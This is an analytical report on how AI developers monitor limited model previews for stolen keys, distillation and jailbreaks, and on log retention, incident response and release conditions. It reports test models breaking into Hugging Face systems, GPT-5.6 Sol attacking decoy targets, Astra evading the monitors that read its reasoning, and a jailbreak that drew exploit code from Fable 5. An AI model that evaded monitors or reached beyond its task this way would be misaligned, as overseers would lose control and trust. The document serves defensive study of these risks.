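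Criminals who use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking, often leave clear traces. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case, investigated by the security company FortiGuard, in which the attackers had a leaked administrator key. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, they used the key to create a new identity, subscribe it to models and start sending requests. An account that suddenly acquires a new identity and starts using models it has never used before deserves an immediate check. However, these first steps happen inside the customer's cloud account, where the model's developer may not see them, so the partner and the reseller have to watch for them when a preview runs through a reseller.

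In another case, criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The requests arrived under the name of the company that owned the key, so a check of the account alone would have found nothing wrong.

None of the malicious cyber operations in Anthropic's September account involved Fable or Mythos, and three weeks should be much too long for a small preview. With fifty partners, the developer can ask each one which networks it uses, how much work it expects to run and whom to call. A key whose use doesn't match those answers then stands out. Theft is hardest to notice when the thief works from inside the partner's network and sends a modest number of requests similar to the partner's own. In that case, the partner's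 security staff may have a better chance of noticing it than the developer.

### Distillation across thousands of accounts

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns that it described in September were larger:

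| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse all of these companies except Xiaomi. They also accuse MiniMax and StepFun.

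The total number of requests can be very large even when each account's use looks ordinary. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign, made through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of at most 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and had 5,380 accounts for the purpose. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day.

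At the rate implied by the earlier count, Alibaba would have collected about 59 million exchanges from May to July. Either the campaign sped up, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. Both are plausible, since Anthropic also reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. A provider can count only the exchanges it has connected to a campaign.

Anthropic looks for that connection in metadata and irregular activity, and tries to attribute a whole group of accounts to one organisation before acting. The Alibaba case shows why, since the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000. Anthropic can also require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

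Each provider sees only part of the misuse because the companies deliberately divide their work among several providers, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities, then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Better protection at one company can therefore shift misuse to a competitor, and each may need the other's records to recognise it.

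Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The access list is probably a large part of the reason, because nobody can open thousands of fake accounts for a model that only vetted organisations may use. A distiller would need stolen keys or a dishonest partner, and millions of exchanges from one partner would be hard to miss.

A smaller collection could be harder to notice. Anthropic's research found that distillation can produce large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Xiaomi's average of 20,000 exchanges a day might be normal for a partner whose agents are checking a large codebase, so a limit on volume isn't enough. The monitor should also check whether the requests fit the partner's work. A browser company's agents should mostly ask about browser code, while someone collecting training data is more likely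 to ask about many unrelated subjects or attach the same instruction to every request.

### False alarms among three thousand accounts

Suppose a preview has 3,000 accounts and someone is misusing three of them. A detector catches 90% of misused accounts and has a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 2.7 of the three misused accounts and about 30 of the other 2,997. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, despite the low false positive rate.

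If each flag takes an hour to investigate, one person can check all of the preview's flags in a week. A service with 3 million accounts and the same detector would flag about 30,000 innocent accounts. If the share of misuse were also the same, it would flag about 2,700 guilty accounts as well, and checking everything would take 16 people a year. The larger service has to ignore most weak signals or leave them to software, while the preview's staff can investigate each one.

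These figures are for one run of the detector. If it runs every day and its mistakes are independent, an innocent account has a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, chance of at least one false flag in a month, and the preview would flag about 780 innocent accounts. But the same unusual, harmless accounts would probably trigger it repeatedly, and staff could record the explanation once. A builder should still ask whether a false positive rate applies to a request, a day or a month, because the answer can greatly change the workload.

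A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it also catches 90% of misuse and wrongly confirms 5% of the flags on innocent accounts, independently of the first check. About 2.4 guilty and 1.5 innocent accounts would remain flagged, so most of the flags would be correct. However, the two checks together would catch 81% of misuse, down from 90% with the first check alone.

A 1% false positive rate may also be optimistic for a cybersecurity preview. Honest partners routinely ask for exploits, so a detector that looks for exploits would flag nearly everyone. Checking whose software the exploit targets is more useful, but even that can cause false alarms, since a bank may have good reason to test software it bought from a vendor.

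### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders can rarely check how well a developer's monitoring works. A partial exception is METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

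The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's internal use of its models, where the worry is what the model itself might do. A preview also needs to monitor its partners, and the review's finding doesn't measure how well Anthropic detects stolen keys or distillation. But internal monitoring should in some ways be easier, because a company has full access to its own records and doesn't have to negotiate with customers over them, so the finding is still a reason to be cautious about any developer's public description of its monitoring.

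Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. METR said that Anthropic removed nothing and that the company's feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusions.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate reply. It had already said on 31 August that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents, and that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic may therefore have been fixing some of the weaknesses before METR published, but no outside evaluation has yet established whether the changes worked.

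## Who keeps the usage logs, for how long, and who may read them

A monitor that looks for misuse across hours and weeks needs stored prompts and outputs to compare. But many of the customers who most want a strong model can't easily let a supplier store this data. A law firm's prompts may contain a client's privileged documents, and a hospital's may contain patient records.

The obstacle is often a contract or an internal rule rather than a legal ban. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies that add another supplier to hold their data must notify all their customers and update contracts. Many regulated companies also have strict rules about who may see certain material, and already have staff trained and cleared to see it.

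Many of these customers therefore wanted zero data retention (ZDR), where the provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. ZDR has always had exceptions. Under its version, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through one of its services until the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Apart from such exceptions, a provider can examine the content of each exchange only as it happens, so it can block a request for an exploit but can't compare that request with earlier ones.

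### June to December 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models. It calls these Covered Models, meaning models whose capabilities have advanced enough to raise the risk from misuse. By 9 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic requires that their prompts and outputs be stored for at least 30 days on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. They are then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer.

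Customers can keep zero data retention (ZDR) for older models if they use Mythos separately. On Anthropic's own API, the retention setting applies to a workspace, so customers can open a new workspace for Mythos and leave their others unchanged. On Microsoft's platform, they need a separate subscription.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic still considered the rule essential.

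On 19 August, five days after the risk report, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which finds patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the data themselves. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, so it probably started well before OpenAI's preview.

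Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR for their internal business applications. The 30-day retention rule is still the default, and the temporary exemption covers only Fable, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Leaving Mythos out seems right because its users need closer monitoring.

Even so, the exemption is a concession, because Anthropic had called stored data essential. For exempt customers, it now has to rely on real-time classifiers and other enforcement that doesn't need stored conversations. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

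The sign-up page for Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the company's latest information, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, with broad availability planned for the autumn. As of early December, Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced broad availability. OpenAI began rolling out PSP on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper that month. It has been published, since OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to an appendix of the paper.

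The same documentation shows that OpenAI's policy is closer to Anthropic's than the August announcements suggested. OpenAI keeps ordinary API customers' prompts and responses in monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for ZDR. It can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. It then has two alternatives:

- **Private Retention with PSP:** OpenAI stores encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, but its staff don't read them unless the law requires it.
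- **Safety Retention:** OpenAI may store exchanges that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. It reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### Where a prompt goes

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example of misuse visible only across conversations. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. For instance, someone at a bank might send the first request on Monday and the second on Thursday.

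Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, Anthropic stores both exchanges, except that for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company stores them. Automated systems scan them and may flag the combination. On Anthropic's own platform, one of a small group of approved reviewers can then open the conversations and judge what the user was doing.

If the bank uses every EFS option, both exchanges go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flag to the bank, whose staff investigate. Anthropic has not made clear whether it also receives a copy of the flag, or what it will do if a customer ignores one. The bank can also choose individually between the options of customer-held storage, its own keys and fully automated review, in any combination.

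PSP with ZDR also uses the bank's storage, but it may store less. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, the system saves an exchange if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. It then encrypts the exchange and writes it to the bank's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where the bank must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record. If the analysis finds a risk, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, and the bank can share the text to appeal.

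| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS with all options | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts rest | Anthropic or the cloud reseller | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | Customer | OpenAI; with customer-managed keys, its key alone can't decrypt the records |
| What the analysis reads | Stored prompts and outputs | A rolling window of traffic | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a rule samples |
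| What reaches the laboratory | Flags and, for approved reviewers, the text | Unclear; flags go to the customer | Category and severity |
| Who reviews a flag | The provider's approved reviewers | Customer | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that its systems can discard the data after analysis and retain only narrow signals. Convective points out that the customer still holds up to 30 days of encrypted conversations and has to protect them.

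PSP's sampling could also let some slow attacks through. Suppose the classifier flags neither of the bank employee's requests, and the rule saves one exchange in ten at random. The system then has only a 1% chance of saving both. If someone splits an attack into five harmless-looking requests, the system has about an 8% chance of saving at least two. A campaign of 10,000 requests would leave about 1,000 records, which should be plenty. OpenAI can reduce this weakness by sampling suspicious accounts more often, or by having the classifier refer exchanges that are much too mild to block.

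### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has given good reasons for storing data but doesn't appear to have published evidence that 30 days is the right length. The misuse it has disclosed varies widely in duration. A 30-day window could hold all the messages from the two-week dating-app fraud, or all the requests that criminals made with a company's stolen key over roughly three weeks, but only about a third of Alibaba's distillation campaign, which ran from May to July.

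A monitor can detect a campaign from part of its traffic, and Alibaba's traffic was heavy enough to stand out within a day. Keeping logs for only 30 days is a more serious limit when requests are rare. If a monitor needs five related requests to recognise an attack and the attacker sends one every ten days, 30 days of logs will contain about three of them, while 90 days will contain about nine. But an attacker who knows how long the logs are kept can wait longer between requests.

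Investigators may need older data too. When Anthropic discovered the gap in its classifiers, it could check almost a year of contractors' conversations because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have lost most of that evidence before it discovered the gap.

Longer storage also exposes more data to theft. A preview that produces 80 gigabytes of prompts and outputs a day holds 2.4 terabytes at any time under a 30-day rule and 7.2 terabytes under a 90-day rule, so a thief who copied the store under the 90-day rule would get three times as much of the partners' code.

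A developer can keep different kinds of data for different periods. It could delete the text after 30 days but keep metadata and classifier scores for a year, which would still show that an account had made a suspicious request every ten days. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, observed in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report on PSP by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. The stored data could be much less revealing than the full conversation.

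The best evidence for a particular retention period would come from the developer's own investigations. Anthropic could rerun its detectors on past cases of misuse with 7, 14, 30 and 90 days of data, and publish how many cases the detectors found with each. If they found nearly as many with 14 days as with 30, customers would have a strong case for a shorter period.

### Customers who review their own staff

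A company's own security team is often the best judge of flagged activity. It can check whether an employee's task required an exploit and ask the employee directly. It can also read privileged or confidential material that outsiders may not see. If someone has stolen the company's key, the company is a victim and has a strong reason to investigate.

Customer-only review of the logs can protect a preview from thieves and disloyal employees, but it works much less well when the customer benefits from the misuse. If a manager has told staff to test a rival's software without permission, the security team may close the flag without telling the developer. If the company is collecting outputs to train its own model, the flag goes to the same company that ordered the collection.

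Vetting makes a dishonest partner less likely but doesn't rule one out, and careless partners may be a more common problem. The customer has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people on duty at night, but the volunteers who maintain an open-source library may not read an alert until the weekend.

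Storage should be cheap. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store, read and transfer the data. Suppose a partner produces 8 gigabytes a day, and its cloud company charges 2 cents a month to store each gigabyte and 9 cents to send one out. Thirty days of data would cost about $5 a month to store and $22 to send to the analysis software once. If the software reread all 30 days of data every day, the transfers would cost about $650 a month, still far less than the salary of someone to respond to the flags.

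Customer-held storage also makes the customer responsible for preserving the evidence. An employee who misuses the model and has administrator rights could delete the records, and so could an intruder who took over the company's cloud account. A developer can require storage that doesn't let anyone delete a record before its expiry date. The developer can also keep an index of the records, as OpenAI does, to make missing ones noticeable.

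### Alerts without the text

From a category and severity alone, OpenAI can tell that something may be wrong but can't check whether its classifier was right. In the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false positive rate, only about one flag in twelve was correct, so a developer that suspended every flagged account without reading anything would cut off about eleven honest users for each guilty one.

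The supplier could ask the customer, but it would then depend on the customer's answer. Gogia also thought that verification, not feasibility, was the hard part of PSP. He said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the supplier to keep the alert. A week later, Anthropic announced EFS, which moved it much closer to OpenAI's position.

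OpenAI has a standard format for alerts about possibly unintended actions, such as a data transfer or a destructive action. Each alert identifies the model and the request and gives one of four broad types. For ordinary customers it can include a short description based on that type, but for ZDR requests that field is empty, so the customer has to find the request in its own records and read it to work out what happened.

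When a developer's software writes a record to the customer's storage, the developer could keep a cryptographic hash instead of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If the customer later shares the conversation in an appeal, the developer can confirm that nobody has edited it. This doesn't help if the customer refuses to share anything.

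In a limited release, the developer can make sharing logs a condition of access. The agreement could let partners keep their logs but require them to show flagged exchanges to a named reviewer after a high-severity alert, perhaps on the partner's own premises. Some banks and law firms would refuse, and the developer would have to decide whether to take their word. With fifty partners, it can decide case by case. That would be hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to do for all the business customers of their generally available models.

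### Data minimisation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. These rules cover information about identifiable people, such as a patient's record or a log of when a named engineer used the model, but usually not a fragment of source code.

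The GDPR permits storage that a company can justify, and businesses routinely let cloud companies hold personal data under contract. Detecting serious crime is a reasonable purpose, and a detector that compares requests over time must store some data. CX Today reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated GDPR requirements, which is too strong as a general statement.

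Storing everything at the supplier for 30 days is harder to justify. If OpenAI can find the same misuse from a sample in the customer's own storage, a regulator may ask why another provider needs the full text. Anthropic could reply that a sample misses slow attacks. That would be a good argument if evidence supported it, which is another reason to publish tests of different retention periods.

EFS and PSP reduce the number of organisations that hold the text, but the data stored in the customer's account are still personal data. The customer still has to justify keeping them, tell people about it where the law requires, and delete them on time. The developer's software still reads the data, so the contract has to specify what it may look for.

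Hospitals in the United States have a somewhat clearer route because health privacy law lets them share patient data with a supplier that signs a suitable agreement. OpenAI allows customers with such an agreement to process patient information on eligible services, even when it retains data. Anthropic specifies which configurations of its Covered Models its customers with such an agreement can use.

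### The log store as a target

An attacker who can't access Mythos may still want its logs for the partners' unfixed flaws. Some attackers would find these more useful than access to the model, because the partners have already found them.

Litigants, as well as thieves, may want the data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Automatic deletion reduces what a court can demand, but Anthropic's 30-day limit exempts data that the law requires the company to keep.

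By default, Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter or suppress. Such a log discourages snooping and helps with an investigation, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from copying a conversation, and someone other than the reviewers has to check the log. Eligible customers can get their own access logs, which show whether anyone at Anthropic has opened their data.

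Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys. A thief who copies the storage disks then gets only unreadable data, and the customer can make everything unreadable by withdrawing its key. A customer under investigation could do this to hide evidence as effectively as by deleting it. The keys also don't protect against someone who takes over the analysis software, which has to decrypt the conversations to read them.

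In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discussed technologies that could protect that step. With confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted everywhere except in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. With remote attestation, the processor supplies signed evidence of which program is running there, and the customer can check that evidence before releasing a key. The analysis software could then read a conversation that no employee can see.

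Tetali also listed difficulties with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a particular problem for misuse detection because a developer may need to change its detector within hours of discovering a new jailbreak, but a customer that must approve every version could take weeks. A customer that approves updates automatically is trusting the developer again. Customers also have to trust the maker of the processor.

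Moving the logs into customers' accounts makes a breach more likely but usually smaller. Suppose each store has a 1% chance of a breach in a year and the risks are independent. With one central store for fifty partners, there is a 1% chance that all fifty lose their data. With fifty separate stores, the chance that at least one partner loses its data is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, but a breach usually affects only one. The average number of partners affected is 0.5 a year in both cases. Separate stores are still better for a preview, because exposing one company's flaws is much less dangerous than exposing every company's at once.

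That advantage depends on how the analysis software gets its access. If one credential opens all fifty stores, an attacker who steals it can read them all, just as with a central store. The developer should therefore use a separate short-lived, read-only credential for each partner and let the partner see each time the software uses it.

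## Answering an alert and deciding whether to widen access

Suppose a thief finds a bank's working API key in a code repository, next to a decoy key that the AI developer planted in the bank's copy of the setup guide. The thief starts using the working key on Friday evening and tries the decoy nine hours later, which wakes the developer's on-call analyst. No laboratory appears to have published a procedure for a stolen preview key, so the response below follows general security practice.

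### One alert from start to finish

| Hours after the first stolen request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The thief uses the bank's key for the first time |
| 9 | The thief tries the decoy, and the alarm reaches the analyst |
| 9.25 | The analyst rules out a scheduled test and sees the bank's working key in use from the same network address |
| 9.5 | The analyst puts a hold on the logs and suspends the key |
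| 10 | The bank's security contact, reached by phone, doesn't recognise the address |
| 12 | A search finds another partner's key in use from a related address, and the analyst suspends that too |
| 14 | The head of the preview decides to keep it open for everyone else |
| 24 | Investigators finish reading the thief's exchanges and warn the maintainers of any software the thief targeted |
| 48 | The bank gets a new key that works only from its own network |

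The analyst could confirm this alert quickly because it came from a decoy. Other alerts are less clear, and suspending a key can stop an honest partner's work overnight. If only one flag in twelve is correct, suspending first makes sense only when the misuse it would prevent is more than eleven times as harmful as the interruption. If nine decoy alarms in ten are real, the misuse need only be more than a ninth as harmful. So the analyst should suspend the key first after a decoy alarm, but phone the partner first when its usage has merely doubled.

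When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. As a middle course, a developer could treat a suspect key the same way, so that the partner can keep working with a less dangerous model while staff decide what to do.

The hold on the logs comes before the suspension because placing it takes seconds and the logs may soon be deleted automatically. The hold should also cover the account's older records, since they may show when the theft began. If the partner stores the text, the developer has to ask the partner to preserve it. The analyst should call the partner on a phone number agreed in advance, because a thief inside the bank's systems may be reading its email. If the evidence points to an approved user, the analyst should call the partner's security team rather than the user's manager, who may have ordered the work.

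Stopping the whole preview makes sense when the cause could affect every partner, such as a flaw in the front server or a shared vendor platform, or when staff can't work out who else got in. A key copied from one bank's repository doesn't by itself justify stopping everyone's access, though the second stolen key in this example should make the developer look for a common supplier. Somebody on duty must have the authority to stop the preview at any hour, including on weekends, so that the decision isn't delayed until the next working day.

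### Time to detection and time to revocation

Time to detection runs from the first unauthorised request until someone at the developer knows about it, and in this case it was nine hours. Time to revocation runs from then until the last stolen credential stops working. It was three hours rather than thirty minutes because the second key worked until hour 12.

The developer should measure the time to detect a problem and the time to contain it separately, because they need different fixes. In the vendor incident that Anthropic described in August, contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Even an instant response would have shortened the exposure by less than half a percent, because nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew.

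A suspension can also take effect later than the control panel shows. If a partner logs in with a token that lasts an hour, the token may keep working until it expires, unless the server checks the account's status at every request. If a model is available on four platforms, the suspension can fail on any of them, so the analyst should try a suspended test key on each before recording when the suspension took effect.

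### The June shutdown

A developer can withdraw a hosted model because every request has to pass through servers that the developer or a reseller controls. Released weights run on other people's machines, so the developer can't withdraw them.

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after receiving a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the models launched, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

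The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic brought the model back on its own services the next day, with the cloud platforms to follow.

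Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the work that legitimate users lost. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days. Subscribers were supposed to have it at no extra cost until 22 June and lost the last ten days of that offer, though Anthropic included it again, with a usage cap, for the first week of July. Security teams that had moved to Mythos 5 could probably go back to Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover other models, but at more than twice the price. Partners outside the United States had to wait longer than American ones. Users are still affected after the shutdown because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

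Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the AI security company Corridor, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw "any factual basis" for the action. According to the Winnipeg Free Press, he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

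Anthropic's tests support Stamos on the facts. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but other researchers with the report could check it. The best defence of the government is that a bypass found so soon after launch might have led to a much broader one. In a brief test before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. That would have justified urgent testing, but it doesn't explain the order against Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and gained nothing from the bypass. The government may have had another reason, but it gave no details in its letter.

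Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. Agreeing on a scale before the next alarm could make a total shutdown less likely, if the government also accepts it. A preview also needs a similar scale for stolen access, based on how many accounts are affected, for how long, and what the model wrote for them.

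### Conditions for widening access

If a developer puts its conditions for wider access in writing before the preview starts, it will find them harder to relax when sales staff want a launch date. Four conditions seem worth requiring, though the thresholds here are only illustrative.

One condition for widening access is that staff have found the cause of every serious alert and no other alert has been open for more than a week. If staff already have a backlog of alerts with fifty partners, it will grow when there are five hundred.

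In a drill, a staff member uses a test key as a thief would, without warning the monitoring team. The team passes if it notices within 24 hours and shuts off the key on every platform within one more hour.

Before widening access, the developer can test its classifiers on real traffic. Reviewers read a random sample of blocked requests to see how many were legitimate, and testers hide known attacks among ordinary requests to see how many get through. The developer might require that the classifiers interrupt fewer than 2% of legitimate sessions and catch at least 95% of the hidden attacks. For partners whose requests the system doesn't block, the developer can apply the same test to the classifier scores in the log.

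**Vendor access has been reviewed.** Someone has compared each vendor's permissions with its current assignment and removed any it doesn't need. This check takes little effort and addresses the route by which outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

The laboratories' published conditions were less specific and mostly concerned the safeguards on the model.

| Release | Stated condition | Main published evidence |
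|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models, as Fable 5 | Safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty; safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| GPT-5.6 | Safeguards constrain misuse, and honest users can finish normal work | Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones |
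| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Refuses 91.5% of requests in tests with cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that it had met the condition it set in April. The bug bounty is decent evidence because outsiders carried out the attacks. The 5% figure comes from early use and includes both justified and mistaken interventions. At that rate, someone with 25 sessions a week would have about a 72% chance of at least one interruption that week, if sessions are independent.

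OpenAI gave no thresholds for GPT-5.6. It opened the series to everyone in July with the administration's approval, and Quartz (2026) reported that federal reviewers had raised concerns for the company to resolve. The reviewers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. This outside check is an advantage over the other two cases, but the public can't tell what the concerns were or what would have led to a refusal. The tenfold figure, which IT Brief UK reported, is hard to use without knowing how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

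OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the most detail on Astra. The company delayed parts of the release. It also paused some training for two weeks, after models it was testing broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. It then built decoy targets into a similar test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

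If attempts are independent, a user who tries twenty times against a 91.5% refusal rate still has about an 83% chance of at least one success, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports an unfavorable result, that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and sometimes evaded the monitors that read this reasoning when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because Astra broke fewer rules in other tests. The decision may have been right, but a threshold set beforehand would have made it easier to judge.

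*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to get that access later. A few days is long enough to find a broken login system but too short to learn much about rare misuse.

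None of these announcements lists resolved alerts, a revocation drill or a vendor review as a condition of release, though the companies may require them internally. Anthropic knew about the vendor incident by the time it launched Fable 5, so a published vendor review would have been especially useful.

### How little a quiet preview proves

If each account has a probability *p* of an incident in a month and accounts are independent, the chance of seeing no incident in *n* account-months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. A higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is approximately

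3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Fifty partners that each go six months without an incident give 300 account-months and an upper bound of 1% a month. With 3,000 accounts, that bound would still allow 30 incidents a month. The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly twenty customers for thirteen days, or fewer than nine account-months. The approximation is poor for so small a number, and the exact bound is about 29%. Even if nothing went wrong, that preview couldn't rule out an incident at more than a quarter of its customers every month.

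The bound covers only incidents that the developer would have detected. If its monitoring catches half of all incidents, the upper bound on the true rate doubles, and if it catches a tenth, the bound rises tenfold. In mid-April, Anthropic would have counted zero known incidents while outsiders were using Mythos Preview. Drills help estimate the share of incidents that monitoring catches, but by the same reasoning, a team that passes ten drills out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of similar intrusions.

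The partners' results are probably not independent either. If all fifty partners use one login system, a month without alerts is weaker evidence about that system than fifty separate months would be. Later customers will also differ from the hand-picked partners, and will usually be riskier.

The developer can still use the bound to choose the size of the next group. If the bound is 1% of accounts a month and staff can handle ten incidents a month, the next group should have no more than about 1,000 accounts. Two months without an incident in that group would add 2,000 account-months and lower the bound to about 0.13%, which would support a much larger group. A developer that goes straight from fifty partners to the public would not have this evidence.

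### Whom to tell, and by when

An incident may also start a legal clock.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
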